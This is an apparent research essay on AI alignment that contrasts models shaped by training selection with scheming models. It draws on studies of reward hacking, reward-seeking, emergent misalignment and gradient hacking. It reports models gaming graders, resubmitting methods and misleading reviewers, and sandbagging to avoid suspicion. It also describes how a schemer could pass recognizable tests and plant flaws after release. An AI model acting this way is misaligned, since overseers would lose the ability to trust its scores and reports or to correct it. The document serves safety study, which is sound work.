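The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 passed its user trial because of a gap of this kind, and probably not by luck. A trial with a different group of users would probably have been just as favourable.

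In the patching example, the trial had the same weakness as the training it was meant to check, because both relied on users' approval. The expert testers who had doubts came closest to providing an independent second test, but the developer went with the favourable figures.

The incident shows that a careful company with several kinds of test can choose a worse model because its test results are good. It doesn't show how often the outer loop selects for gaps, since it is only one release out of several and became known because users complained. The flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to act within days, but a subtler fault could have lasted much longer.

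### Automated researchers at Anthropic

AI systems can now run a similar loop far faster than OpenAI's staff did with GPT-4o. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which agents built on its model Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods, try them and build on the best. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and reward hacking, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

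Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agents shared their scores and code. They tried between 44 and 221 methods per problem. For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

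$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

where the baseline is the untrained model's score. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the distance. The program combined the benchmarks by a geometric mean, which is zero if any of them fails to improve. A method that closed 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, where an ordinary average would give it 53%. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

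To guard against overfitting, the researchers let the agents know the names of the benchmarks but never see their questions, and kept one further benchmark completely hidden for each problem. They also used Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through invented conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### Whether the gains held elsewhere

The best methods closed from 26% of the distance (for flattery) to 96% (for reward hacking). On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten problems. The selected methods also did better in almost all the Petri audits, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers chose which methods to audit from the leaders on the hidden benchmark, so, as they point out, it was no longer a held-out test for that choice. Petri was still a held-out test because they didn't use its results to select anything.

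This is encouraging evidence that fast iteration against several tests can produce real improvements. However, the hidden benchmarks were fairly similar to the visible ones, because the researchers deliberately chose tests of the same underlying fault in new settings. For example, a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might have no effect on a model that lies because someone instructs it to, and the hidden benchmark for deception was not designed to test this.

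Testing on several benchmarks turned out to be important. Chen and colleagues let a team optimize for only one benchmark of prompt injection, in which a model obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark and 69.4% on a second, but only 2.0% on a third, and it made the model worse on a fourth (−11.9%). A developer who checked only one of the three other benchmarks would have concluded either that the method worked generally or that it didn't, depending on which one they checked.

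They repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Each of three teams of eight agents optimized for a different benchmark. Every team made progress on its own benchmark, but its winner's average change was close to zero on the three benchmarks the team had not seen.

Those runs also illustrate a gap in safety testing, because a model can score well on a test of harmful requests by refusing almost everything. On one benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the distance, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. In the worst cases, the models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. Without the separate check on refusals, iteration would have heavily favoured the rejected methods.

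### Diminishing returns and lucky scores

For two of the problems, the researchers also audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower Petri scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from moving up to the middle, with little or none from there to the top. True quality flattens similarly in the best-of-$n$ curves, but there it later falls. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per problem are too few to establish the shape. The benchmarks may have provided no further useful information, the small models may have been close to their limit, or the gains may still have been growing slowly.

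Some of the leaders' advantage was probably luck. The benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each. If 150 methods all had a true score of 50% on such a benchmark, the best would typically score about 59% by chance. The researchers acknowledge that this effect inflates their best scores. It also affects their comparison with 28 human researchers, whose ideas scored lower than the agents' best methods. The human researchers also had no chance to refine their ideas before submitting them.

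Some agents worked out on their own that they could benefit from luck. A monitor and a later review identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents used training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well.

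Selection does not require agents to plan to mislead a reviewer. Resubmitting a method would have the same effect on a leaderboard if the agent had forgotten its first attempt, or if a human team had repeated a run for a good reason and kept the higher score.

### Research that no benchmark can check

Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks can measure. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) consider research that people have to judge for themselves, such as arguments that a system is safe. They expect optimization pressure to concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. This applies Wentworth's point about human feedback to alignment research itself.

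They also warn that mistakes by AI systems with shared weights and training data may be more correlated than those of a group of people. If so, agreement among several agents is weaker evidence than it appears. The Anthropic study faces this risk to some extent, because Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final review of suspected cheating. The count of 39 therefore includes only the cheating these checks could detect.

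Chen and colleagues argue that their setting is safer because a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, determines whether a method works. That removes one source of error, but the methods that succeeded by refusing harmless requests show that a benchmark can also be wrong. People had to think of that failure and add a check for it.

In an early trial on a more powerful model, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. They tried more than 50 sets of training data, and the best closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agents used Petri to guide the search, so the 65% is a score they optimized for and not a held-out result. The researchers also did not test whether any of the improvements in the study would survive extensive reinforcement learning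 on other tasks.

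## How selection pressure differs from a scheming model

Most of the failures in these searches could have happened with models that don't plan. A scheming model could also earn high scores, pass its tests and cause trouble after release, but for a different reason. Some precautions that work well against selection would do little against a scheming model.

### What scheming requires

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the standard account of scheming, which it calls deceptive alignment. Its example is a robot on a grid of nine squares. The robot's developers want it to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It runs five times, and the developers can correct it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in either of those runs, they change its goal to A, so it reaches B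 just once. If it goes to A both times, they leave it alone, and it reaches B in the remaining three runs.

Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this behaviour. The model's goal has to extend beyond the updates that training makes. The model has to know that training is selecting for something, and roughly what. And it has to expect the threat of correction to end, either because training stops or because the model can do something to end it. A simple inequality shows why waiting makes sense only if all three hold:

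$$q\,G > g$$

Here $g$ is how much the model could achieve for its goal by acting now, $G$ is how much a later opportunity would be worth to it, and $q$ is how much it thinks good behaviour raises its chance of getting that opportunity. For the robot, $g$ is 1, $G$ is 3 and $q$ is 1. If the robot cared only about the current run, $G$ would be 0. If it didn't know about the corrections, or expected them to continue forever, $q$ would be 0.

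The robot also benefits greatly from knowing which run it is in. If it can't tell, the best it can do is go to B with the same probability $p$ every time. Its average number of visits to B is then

$$p + (1-p)\,p + 3p\,(1-p)^2$$

which peaks at about 1.13 when $p$ is 5/9. (The paper gives a $p$ of about 0.61.) That is barely better than the one visit it gets by going to B at once, so in this example nearly all the benefit of waiting comes from knowing when training has ended.

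*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses a narrower definition, in which a schemer does well in training in order to gain power later for itself or other AI systems. It has to understand its situation and care about what happens after the current episode, the period over which training pushes the model to earn reward. That period can be longer than the developers think. For example, Carlsmith cites Krueger's experiments, in which some learners cooperated with their future selves even though the researchers had set them to ignore future rewards.

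Some current evaluations use a looser definition. The annotators for *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, look for a long-term goal of self-protection or power and a deliberate attempt to hide it. Giving a harmless-sounding reason for an action can count as hiding. But a model could learn to describe its work in reassuring terms simply because raters liked that, so the annotators have to judge whether the wording hides a goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming with the search for language in apes, notes a large literature on unwanted behaviour caused by badly specified goals. Such behaviour is a reason to look for scheming but not an example of it.

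### Are the conditions likely to occur together?

Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has had standard training on long, real-world tasks. He says the number comes from his gut. His main worry is that almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to do well in training, while the honest goals that lead to good performance are much more specific. But he thinks scheming might not help the model, because training could keep changing its goal however well it behaved. Planning for a distant goal also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's score in training.

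Some sceptics put the chance of scheming below 1% for the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society. Their argument depends on the order in which a model acquires understanding and goals. Pre-training gives it a good idea of what it means to follow instructions and behave ethically, but little reason to develop long-term goals, since the loss scores each token separately. When later training starts to give the model goals, the easiest change is to connect them to the ideas it already has. If it picks up a slightly wrong goal, it will make mistakes that training can correct, as long as it isn't yet hiding that goal.

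Gradient descent would also have trouble adding the missing conditions one at a time, because each small change has to raise the score by itself. A slightly longer-term goal doesn't raise the score of a model that has no knowledge of its training, and that knowledge doesn't lead a model to scheme if it has no long-term goal. The same limit applies to multi-step exploits that training can find only if every step earns reward.

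The two estimates are closer than they look, because Carlsmith's covers only models that have coherent goals and understand their situation. If only one powerful system in 25 were like that, his estimate would come to 1% of all powerful systems.

The sceptical argument is fairly convincing about pre-training but weaker about long reinforcement learning, where knowing how a program grades the work can raise the score even for a model with no long-term goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during training. On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, they explicitly reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of the records and acted to please it in 39–42%. So models can meet the condition about knowledge without meeting the others. The sceptics also assume that corrections point towards the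 intended goal, which is not true of answers that fall in a gap.

### The two pressures compared

| | Selection pressure | Scheming model |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the behaviour | How well similar behaviour has scored | The model's own goal, with the score as a means |
| Information | Marks on the behaviour sampled | Anything the model knows or can infer |
| Timing | Whenever a situation triggers the habit | When the model expects acting to pay |
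| First attempt | Needs earlier successes that earned reward | Can work without any |
| Failures in different settings | Similar, because the habit is the same | Possibly coordinated towards one end |
| Harm | A by-product of scoring well | Possibly a means to the goal |
| When training stops | No further reinforcement, but the habit remains | Less reason to keep behaving well |

Carlsmith illustrates the difference in harm with two programmers. One writes code to impress a supervisor who can't read it, and the code has bugs. The other writes code that embezzles money without the supervisor noticing. The supervisor may miss the problem in both cases, but the embezzler chose what goes wrong.

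Selection can respond to less information than a schemer can. If developers announce a new rule but never apply it when marking, the rule doesn't enter the update formula, so selection can't respond to it. A scheming model that reads the announcement can respond immediately. Because a schemer acts on what it believes, it can also be mistaken. For example, a robot might think training has ended after one run and head for B too soon.

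A schemer doesn't need to practise a harmful act during training. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model could hardly discover by trial and error that the threat of correction will end, so it would have to work this out or suspect it from the start. Selection can also lead to a harmful act that never occurred in training, but only as an extension of behaviour that did.

The difference in timing affects how much warning developers get. Suppose two independent checks each miss 1% of harmful changes to a company's software, so both miss one in 10,000. If an assistant makes a harmful change in every job out of habit, about one in 10,000 gets past both checks. The checks catch the other 9,999, and the developers soon know they have a problem. A schemer that could recognize the one job where both checks would fail could behave well in all the others. One harmful change gets through in each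 case, but the schemer makes no failed attempts that would warn the developers. Few schemers would have such exact knowledge, and Carlsmith suggests that fear of being caught might make them very cautious.

Copies of a model share the same parameters, so a learned habit can cause the same failure in thousands of places at once. These failures are a serious risk, but one makes another easier only by accident. Copies that share a long-term goal could deliberately help each other. For example, one could leave a weakness in software because another might use it a year later.

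The two cases also differ after training ends. The assistant keeps overwriting tests out of habit, although developers may still select among new versions. A schemer may stop cooperating once it no longer expects to be corrected. Release alone may not change that expectation, because developers can usually still withdraw or retrain a released model.

### The coding assistant as habit and as scheme

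In the first story, training gradually reinforces the habit of overwriting tests, until the coding assistant does it whenever an honest repair fails. After release, it does the same in customers' projects, even where nobody counts passing tests. It hides the edits only if hiding them also earned reward during training. When the developers lock the test files and train it further, the habit fades, although the assistant may learn another way to cheat.

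In the second story, the assistant has a goal of controlling as many computers as it can, and it knows that the developers would retrain it if they found out. During training it does whatever scores best. If that means overwriting tests, it does so, and the developers see the same rising scores as in the first story. When they lock the files, it goes back to honest repairs. After release it does good work for months. Then a customer asks it to repair the software that controls access to a data centre, and it leaves a flaw there that it can use later. It has never done this before, and no reward has encouraged it to.

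| Observation | If it is a learned habit | If the model is scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites tests when this earns reward | Expected | Expected |
| Stops after the developers repair the score | Expected after more training | Expected, perhaps at once |
| Does harm after release that no test revealed | Possible if the tests missed that situation | Possible once the model sees an opportunity |
| Overwrites tests where this gains nothing | Expected | Unlikely |
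| Changes its behaviour on reading about a new marking rule | Unlikely for a simple habit | Expected if the rule matters to its plan |
| Carries out a long, new plan at the first attempt | Unlikely | Possible if it is capable enough |

The first three observations do little to show which story is true. The other three would help more, though none is conclusive. For example, a schemer might overwrite tests for no gain because it has misjudged the situation or has picked up the habit too.

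Concealment is also weaker evidence of scheming than it seems. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Mythos. A model had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, and it deliberately handed in worse work because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model planned and deceived, but it could have done so just to get a good mark on that task, so we would need other evidence to conclude that it had a goal that outlasts training.

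Developers who kept earlier versions of the model can check whether the behaviour grew gradually as it earned reward, as we would expect from selection. A schemer may also have developed in stages, so its earlier versions might show clumsier attempts at the same thing. But a complicated harmful act with no trace in earlier versions would be hard to explain as a learned habit.

### Models that pursue the score itself

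Some models may fit neither description because they deliberately pursue a high score but have no goal beyond it. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, distinguishes three kinds of model that could do extremely well in training. Fitness-seekers pursue reward or something close to it, such as influence over how the model behaves after release. Schemers pursue that influence as a means to further goals. Kludges are bundles of heuristics that together produce high-scoring behaviour. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the best-adapted examples of all three would behave the same way in training.

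Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell whether a model follows the grader or its developers. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grading program that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

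A late version of o3, taken from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, but only 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers hadn't rewarded either copy for breaking the promise, so the difference came from what each copy believed about the grader rather than from a fixed habit of finishing tasks no matter what.

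The experiment can't show why the model followed the grader. A schemer that believed a grader was watching might make the same choices to avoid correction, and the researchers' definition of reward-seeking deliberately covers both cases. Carlsmith suggests that developers could tell the two apart by openly and credibly offering reward for bad behaviour. A model that sought only reward would accept, while a schemer might refuse because revealing itself could lose it a much larger opportunity later.

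Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that pure reward-seekers are less dangerous at first than what it calls classic schemers. Each copy cares only about its own reward, so it would readily report another copy if doing so increased that reward. Reward-seekers also have little reason to prepare for events years away, and they often misbehave openly because the current task is their only chance for reward. This comparison is based on the model's initial aims, which Redwood Research warns could change during use, for instance if one copy adopted an ambitious goal and passed it on to others. A much more capable reward-seeker could also try to take control of whatever determines its reward.

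### Held-out tests and repairs

Passing a held-out test that grades work in a new way is good evidence against a learned gap, because training has had no chance to fit the model to that test. If the assistant scores well by overwriting tests, it will do badly when the developers run its code against a separate copy of the tests. A schemer doesn't rely on a particular weakness in the score, so it can pass the new test if it realizes that developers are testing it.

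As a hypothetical example, suppose that of 100 models, 80 are sound, 15 have learned a gap and 5 are schemers. Of the sound models, 95% pass the test, compared with 10% of those with a learned gap. Schemers recognize the test 90% of the time and pass by behaving well. They fail the rest of the time.

| | Before testing | After passing one test | After passing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
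| Learned gap | 15% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Scheming | 5% | 5.5% | 5.3% |

The second column assumes one such test, and the third assumes two independent ones. The tests nearly eliminate the models with a learned gap but barely change the share of schemers. This result depends heavily on how recognizable the tests are. If the schemers recognized each test only half the time, their share would fall to about 3% after one test and below 2% after two.

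A model can recognize a test without being a schemer. When Højmark and colleagues showed models the grader's preference and the users' preference directly, some models concluded that they were being tested and chose the users' preference because they expected graders to reward that. Passing is weaker evidence about any model that does this, whatever its goal. When good tests stop finding faults, there may be few faults left, the tests may all be missing the same one, or the model may be adapting to the tests. Developers can look for missed faults with more varied tests, but these are less informative if the model recognizes them all.

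Correcting the score has a similar limitation. If the developers close the gap and continue training, overwriting tests no longer raises the score, and the model learns to fix the code instead, at least where it can. But if they stop training as soon as they close the gap, the habit will remain.

Repairing the score changes which behaviour is rewarded, but a schemer can adapt without changing its goal. While it cooperates fully, its goal barely affects its answers, so training has little to correct. Hubinger and colleagues call this the crystallization of the goal. But if the goal has no effect on the answers, little keeps it fixed either, and Carlsmith thinks it might drift, or change as training adjusts other parts of the model. Repairing the score may therefore remove a schemer's goal by accident, but developers can't count on it.

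### A heuristic that responds to signs of testing

A bundle of heuristics could include a rule for behaving well during evaluations. Suppose a reviewer reads the coding assistant's work in half of its training exercises, and the instructions reveal which half. Overwriting tests loses marks in the reviewed exercises and earns marks in the rest, so training will favour overwriting tests only when no reviewer is reading. Ofria's digital organisms, which couldn't plan, developed much the same pattern when they stopped replicating in his test environment.

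Selection most easily produces behaviour that depends on supervision when it acts in opposite directions in supervised and unsupervised settings. Sceptics about scheming stress this feature of Ofria's experiment, because developers don't normally update a released model in ways that reward it for breaking their rules. But opposing selection isn't always necessary, since a habit that training penalizes only when a reviewer is present may survive elsewhere. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that in a model already given traits that led to scheming, reinforcement learning could strengthen behaviour that depended on supervision even though the reward did not favour scheming.

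The objection shows that a model can behave well in tests and badly outside them without being a schemer. It also weakens the case for held-out tests. A new test will expose the assistant's rule if the rule depends on one phrase in the instructions and the test omits that phrase. But the rule may instead depend on a broad idea of what a test looks like, which a language model could have learned from its training data. In that case, the new test may trigger the rule too.

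Even then, such a rule doesn't give the assistant a reason to wait for a better opportunity, give up reward now for a later gain, or help another copy. Real models may combine rules with goals. Carlsmith compares this to an employee who both enjoys good performance reviews and wants to keep the salary that comes with them. For mixed models, he suggests asking whether the combination produces the behaviour that makes schemers dangerous, such as hiding bad intentions even when revealing them would earn reward, or working towards a takeover long after the current task.

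### A planner that exploits its own values

A planner, by contrast, may choose a plan because its value function overrates the result, like the agent that makes fake diamonds. The agent doesn't need to have been rewarded for fakes before, because it compares plans by imagining their results. It can therefore exploit a flaw on its first attempt, which selection by training normally can't do.

Such an agent does not have to be a schemer. It may know nothing about its training, expect no later opportunity, and make the fakes in full view of its developers. It would hide them only if the highest-rated plan included hiding them. So the ability to succeed at the first attempt comes from planning, whether or not the plan involves scheming.

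The debate over whether agents would plan this way is partly about efficiency. An agent that searches every possible plan wastes effort protecting its values from errors the search turns up, so a well-designed agent might search less widely. But an agent that searches more widely might outcompete more cautious ones. Neither argument settles how trained models will plan. If a model does search widely, though, developers can't infer from a clean training record that it won't find a flaw later.

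### Which worst case to assume

Because training selects for whatever scores well, it is reasonable to assume that it will find any gap within its reach that scores better than honest work, and that another gap will remain after each repair. The resulting habit should be expected in every copy of the model, on trivial and important jobs alike. But selection doesn't justify assuming that the model will save its failures for the worst moment or choose the most harmful of several equally rewarding behaviours. There is also no reason to expect the model to hide anything when hiding has earned no reward, unless a broader habit of concealment has carried over.

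The possibility of scheming justifies those further assumptions. Developers who take it seriously have to allow for a model that behaves well for a long time and then, without warning, does something harmful to serve its own goal. They should give little weight to good results on tests the model can recognize, and consider whether several copies might work together. A schemer is still limited by what it knows and can do, so they need not assume that it knows everything.

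Evidence for one set of assumptions doesn't necessarily support the other. If a model overwrites tests, developers have good reason to distrust its score, but only weak evidence that it has a goal lasting beyond training. Guarding against a schemer also doesn't address selection pressure. A company could block every dangerous action its coding assistant could take and still end up with broken code and tests that always pass.

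## How selection can produce a model that acts as an adversary

Training that gives a coding assistant a habit of overwriting tests might also make it work against its developers if the training continues. Researchers have proposed that training first rewards a gap, the model then begins to pursue high scores in general, and it finally misbehaves in ways unrelated to scores. The evidence that training reinforces the gaps within its reach is strong, but the evidence gets weaker with each later step.

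### From one trick to a set of tricks

A hack can carry over to tasks where it never earned a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models that learned to hack in one exercise also hacked on other programming problems, though less often on a harder set, where cheating was also more difficult.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) tested this more broadly in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide range of software tasks with loopholes, without telling the models about the loopholes. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked. For one group of tasks, the researchers varied the tests so that no single trick should have worked on all of them. The models still found one that did. They replaced the program that runs the test commands with a dummy that always reports success.

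Both models then cheated more often than their untrained versions on new tasks, including a match against a chess program. In a maze task, however, the model rarely searched the files for the code that calculated its reward, although it successfully exploited that code when it did search. In many other tasks it tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks but only a slight drive to use them. They add that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a stronger drive.

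### From tricks to the score itself

A score-seeking model works out what earns a high score and does that, whether or not the developers want it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model that marks every difficult test as one to skip may be hacking by rote, without any idea of a grader, while a score-seeker may behave well if good behaviour earns a high score. In one of the paper's examples, a version of o3 saved late in training was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with a stray block of data implying that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

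Training in reward hacking can strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues again used pairs of copies taught opposite facts about a grader, this time about which of two coding styles it preferred, and compared how often the copies used one of the styles:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers it}) - \text{rate}(\text{grader prefers the other})$$

A model that ignored the grader would have a gap of about 0. The average gap was 33 points for GPT-OSS 120b and 86 points for a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack. A Kimi K2.5 model with the same kind of training changed far less.

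That large increase doesn't necessarily conflict with the idea of a mere toolkit, because the two experiments tested different things. Højmark and colleagues gave the model the grader's preference, so it only had to act on it. In the maze, the model had to look for that kind of information itself. A model may readily follow a score it knows about but make little effort to discover one.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, concludes that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, their main aim seemed to be to understand how the scorer worked.

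A model can pursue a score without having a long-term goal. How far it plans ahead depends on which actions it believes will be rewarded together. If it gets a mark after each small programming job, it has little time to do anything drastic before the mark arrives. Redwood Research warns that a model which treated its whole period of use as one long episode could have much more to gain from seizing control of the marking. It is also unclear what a score-seeking model would do after release, when there may be no score. It might carry on as if it were still in training, or its other motives might take over, which could make its behaviour better or worse.

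### From hacking to wider misconduct

Some models that learn to hack also begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) produced it by training the open model Llama-3.3-70B for only 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The instructions described tricks for passing the tests, such as ending the program before any test ran.

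They then tested the model for misconduct in three ways. First, the auditing tool Petri put it through 101 invented situations. In the second test, the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and it had information it could use for blackmail to prevent the installation. In the third, it assisted traders at a firm that would expand the model's role if one more human manager broke the rules, and it could fabricate a violation. Misconduct rose as the model began to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to hack.

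In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a weaker effect when they tried to reproduce an Anthropic result of this kind. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In one version, the instructions described three hacks but asked the model not to use them. In another, the models learned about the hacks beforehand from about 70,000 invented documents.

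The models learned to hack in most runs, but the misconduct was uneven. In the version with instructions, the worst runs had an overall misconduct score of only 4–6%. The worst run with documents scored 12.8%, mostly because the model framed its colleague in 65% of attempts, while its rates on three other tests were between 2.5% and 5.5%. Among the comparison models, which were trained on the same tasks with the hacks disabled, the 7-billion-parameter model also drifted slightly towards misconduct, so hacking may not explain all of the increase in that case.

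Yudelson and Ivanov's models hacked frequently but scored close to zero on six tests of wider misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes failed the test about the monitoring system, but it had also done so before training. Both models developed emergent misalignment when the researchers trained them directly on examples of insecure code, so neither was immune to it.

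The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement, since GPT-OSS 120b also showed little increase in misconduct when Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in its instructions. It may also matter that Jose and Stastny, like Golechha and colleagues, told their models about the hacks, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov left theirs to discover them. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that reading about reward hacking may teach a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps one that belongs to a malicious character. Without that idea, a model might just learn separate tricks. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess, because no experiment has yet varied only what the models knew in advance.

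On present evidence, hacking can lead to wider misconduct but often doesn't. The misconduct in these tests also falls well short of scheming, because a model can frame a colleague when it gets the chance without having planned to.

### What the model takes a hack to mean

How much learning a hack leads to other misconduct may depend on how the instructions describe the hack. Jose and Stastny repeated their training with an added statement that the only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but its misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack.

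The added statement leaves the gap and the reward for exploiting it unchanged, but it may change what training reinforces along with the hack. If a model associates hacking with bad conduct, an update that makes hacking more likely may also reinforce bad conduct more generally. If the instructions permit the hack, hacking complies with them, so the update has less bad conduct to reinforce.

Golechha and colleagues didn't get the same benefit. In their small comparison of six sets of instructions, misconduct on two tests was highest when the instructions allowed or encouraged hacking. They later agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide margins of error made this hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov did the opposite, telling their models that hacking was evil and that they must never do it. Hacking fell briefly, then recovered, and again there was almost no effect on wider conduct.

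Teaching the model in advance that hacking is acceptable worked badly. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents which presented hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking and defended this view in debate. But when it learned to hack, its misconduct scores in four runs were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four highest of nine scores would all come from the runs with documents is

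$$\frac{1}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.8\%$$

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, though they described hacking favourably, strengthened an existing link between hacking and misconduct. A further experiment supports the idea that such links matter. When a model read documents that associated reward hackers with judging actions by their consequences, and then learned to hack, it judged actions this way in many more of its answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack without reading these documents had no such effect.

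These results suggest that tests that ask a model for its opinions can be misleading. Developers who relied on the model's stated view of hacking would have expected the documents to help.

### Longer tasks and longer-term goals

To become a schemer, a model would need a goal that outlasts its current task. Developers increasingly train models on long tasks, which reward persistence. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single wrong turn ruins it. A model with a 99% chance of staying on course at each step completes 37% of its attempts, while one with a 99.9% chance completes 90%. Training on such tasks will favour the second model, and having one clear goal is a good way to stay on course.

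Selection could also favour a lasting goal because, as Carlsmith noted, such a goal can give a model a reason to do well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also predicts that selection will favour a competent model with a long-term goal. Redwood Research adds that a single goal that applies everywhere may be reinforced in more situations than any narrow habit.

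But a model can stay on course for 100 steps without having a goal that extends to step 101. A score-seeker would do as well on the task as a schemer, so the score can't distinguish them. The schemer also has to reason that the score is only a means to its real goal. Redwood Research argues that if training never uses this extra reasoning, it may fade, leaving a model that simply pursues the score. There is also some evidence against growing coherence. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent over longer stretches of work. However, those were untargeted mistakes by existing models, and training on much longer tasks might change the pattern.

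Repeatedly testing models and discarding the ones that fail could leave developers with mostly models that hide their aims. In an invented example, developers have 20 models that seek scores openly and one that hides a longer-term aim. Their tests catch 90% of open score-seekers and 10% of hidden ones. After one round of discarding the models they catch, they can expect 2 open score-seekers and 0.9 hidden ones to remain. After two rounds, they can expect 0.2 and 0.81. The total has fallen from 21 to about 1, a great improvement, but the hidden share has risen from 5% to 80%. If the developers train against the tests instead of discarding models, they may also teach open score-seekers to hide.

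Long-term goals might also arise after training. Redwood Research suggests that an especially ambitious task could prompt such a goal, or that a score-seeker might reconsider its aims when it finds no score to pursue. A model that seeks immediate reward has little reason to preserve that aim, so even a weak long-term goal could prevail on reflection. This is the most speculative part of the path, but it gives developers a reason to watch for score-seeking early, while a model may still reveal it openly.

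### A model that influences its own training

A model might also influence its own training. Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* uses that name for a deceptive model acting on purpose so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. In the usual picture, an agent inside a larger network makes the network's answers worse whenever the rest of the network departs from the agent's goal, so moving towards that goal lowers the loss.

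*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, an analysis from the research group EleutherAI, identifies a confusion in this account. When the training data are fixed, so is the loss for every possible setting of the parameters, which means that changing a model's parameters moves it across the loss landscape without changing the landscape's shape. The agent appears to reshape the landscape only if we hold the agent's own parameters fixed and look at how the loss varies with the others.

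A toy example shows the difference. Let $b$ stand for the rest of the network and $a$ for how strongly the agent spoils the answers, where $a$ can't be negative:

$$L(a, b) = (b - 3)^2 + a\,(b - 5)^2$$

Task performance is best at $b = 3$, but the agent wants $b = 5$. If $a$ stays at 3, the loss is lowest at $b = 4.5$, close to what the agent wants. But gradient descent also adjusts $a$. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $(b-5)^2$, which is 0.25 at that point, so the next step reduces $a$. As $a$ shrinks, $b$ moves back towards 3, which makes $a$ shrink faster. Training ends with $a = 0$ and $b = 3$, and the agent has lost its influence.

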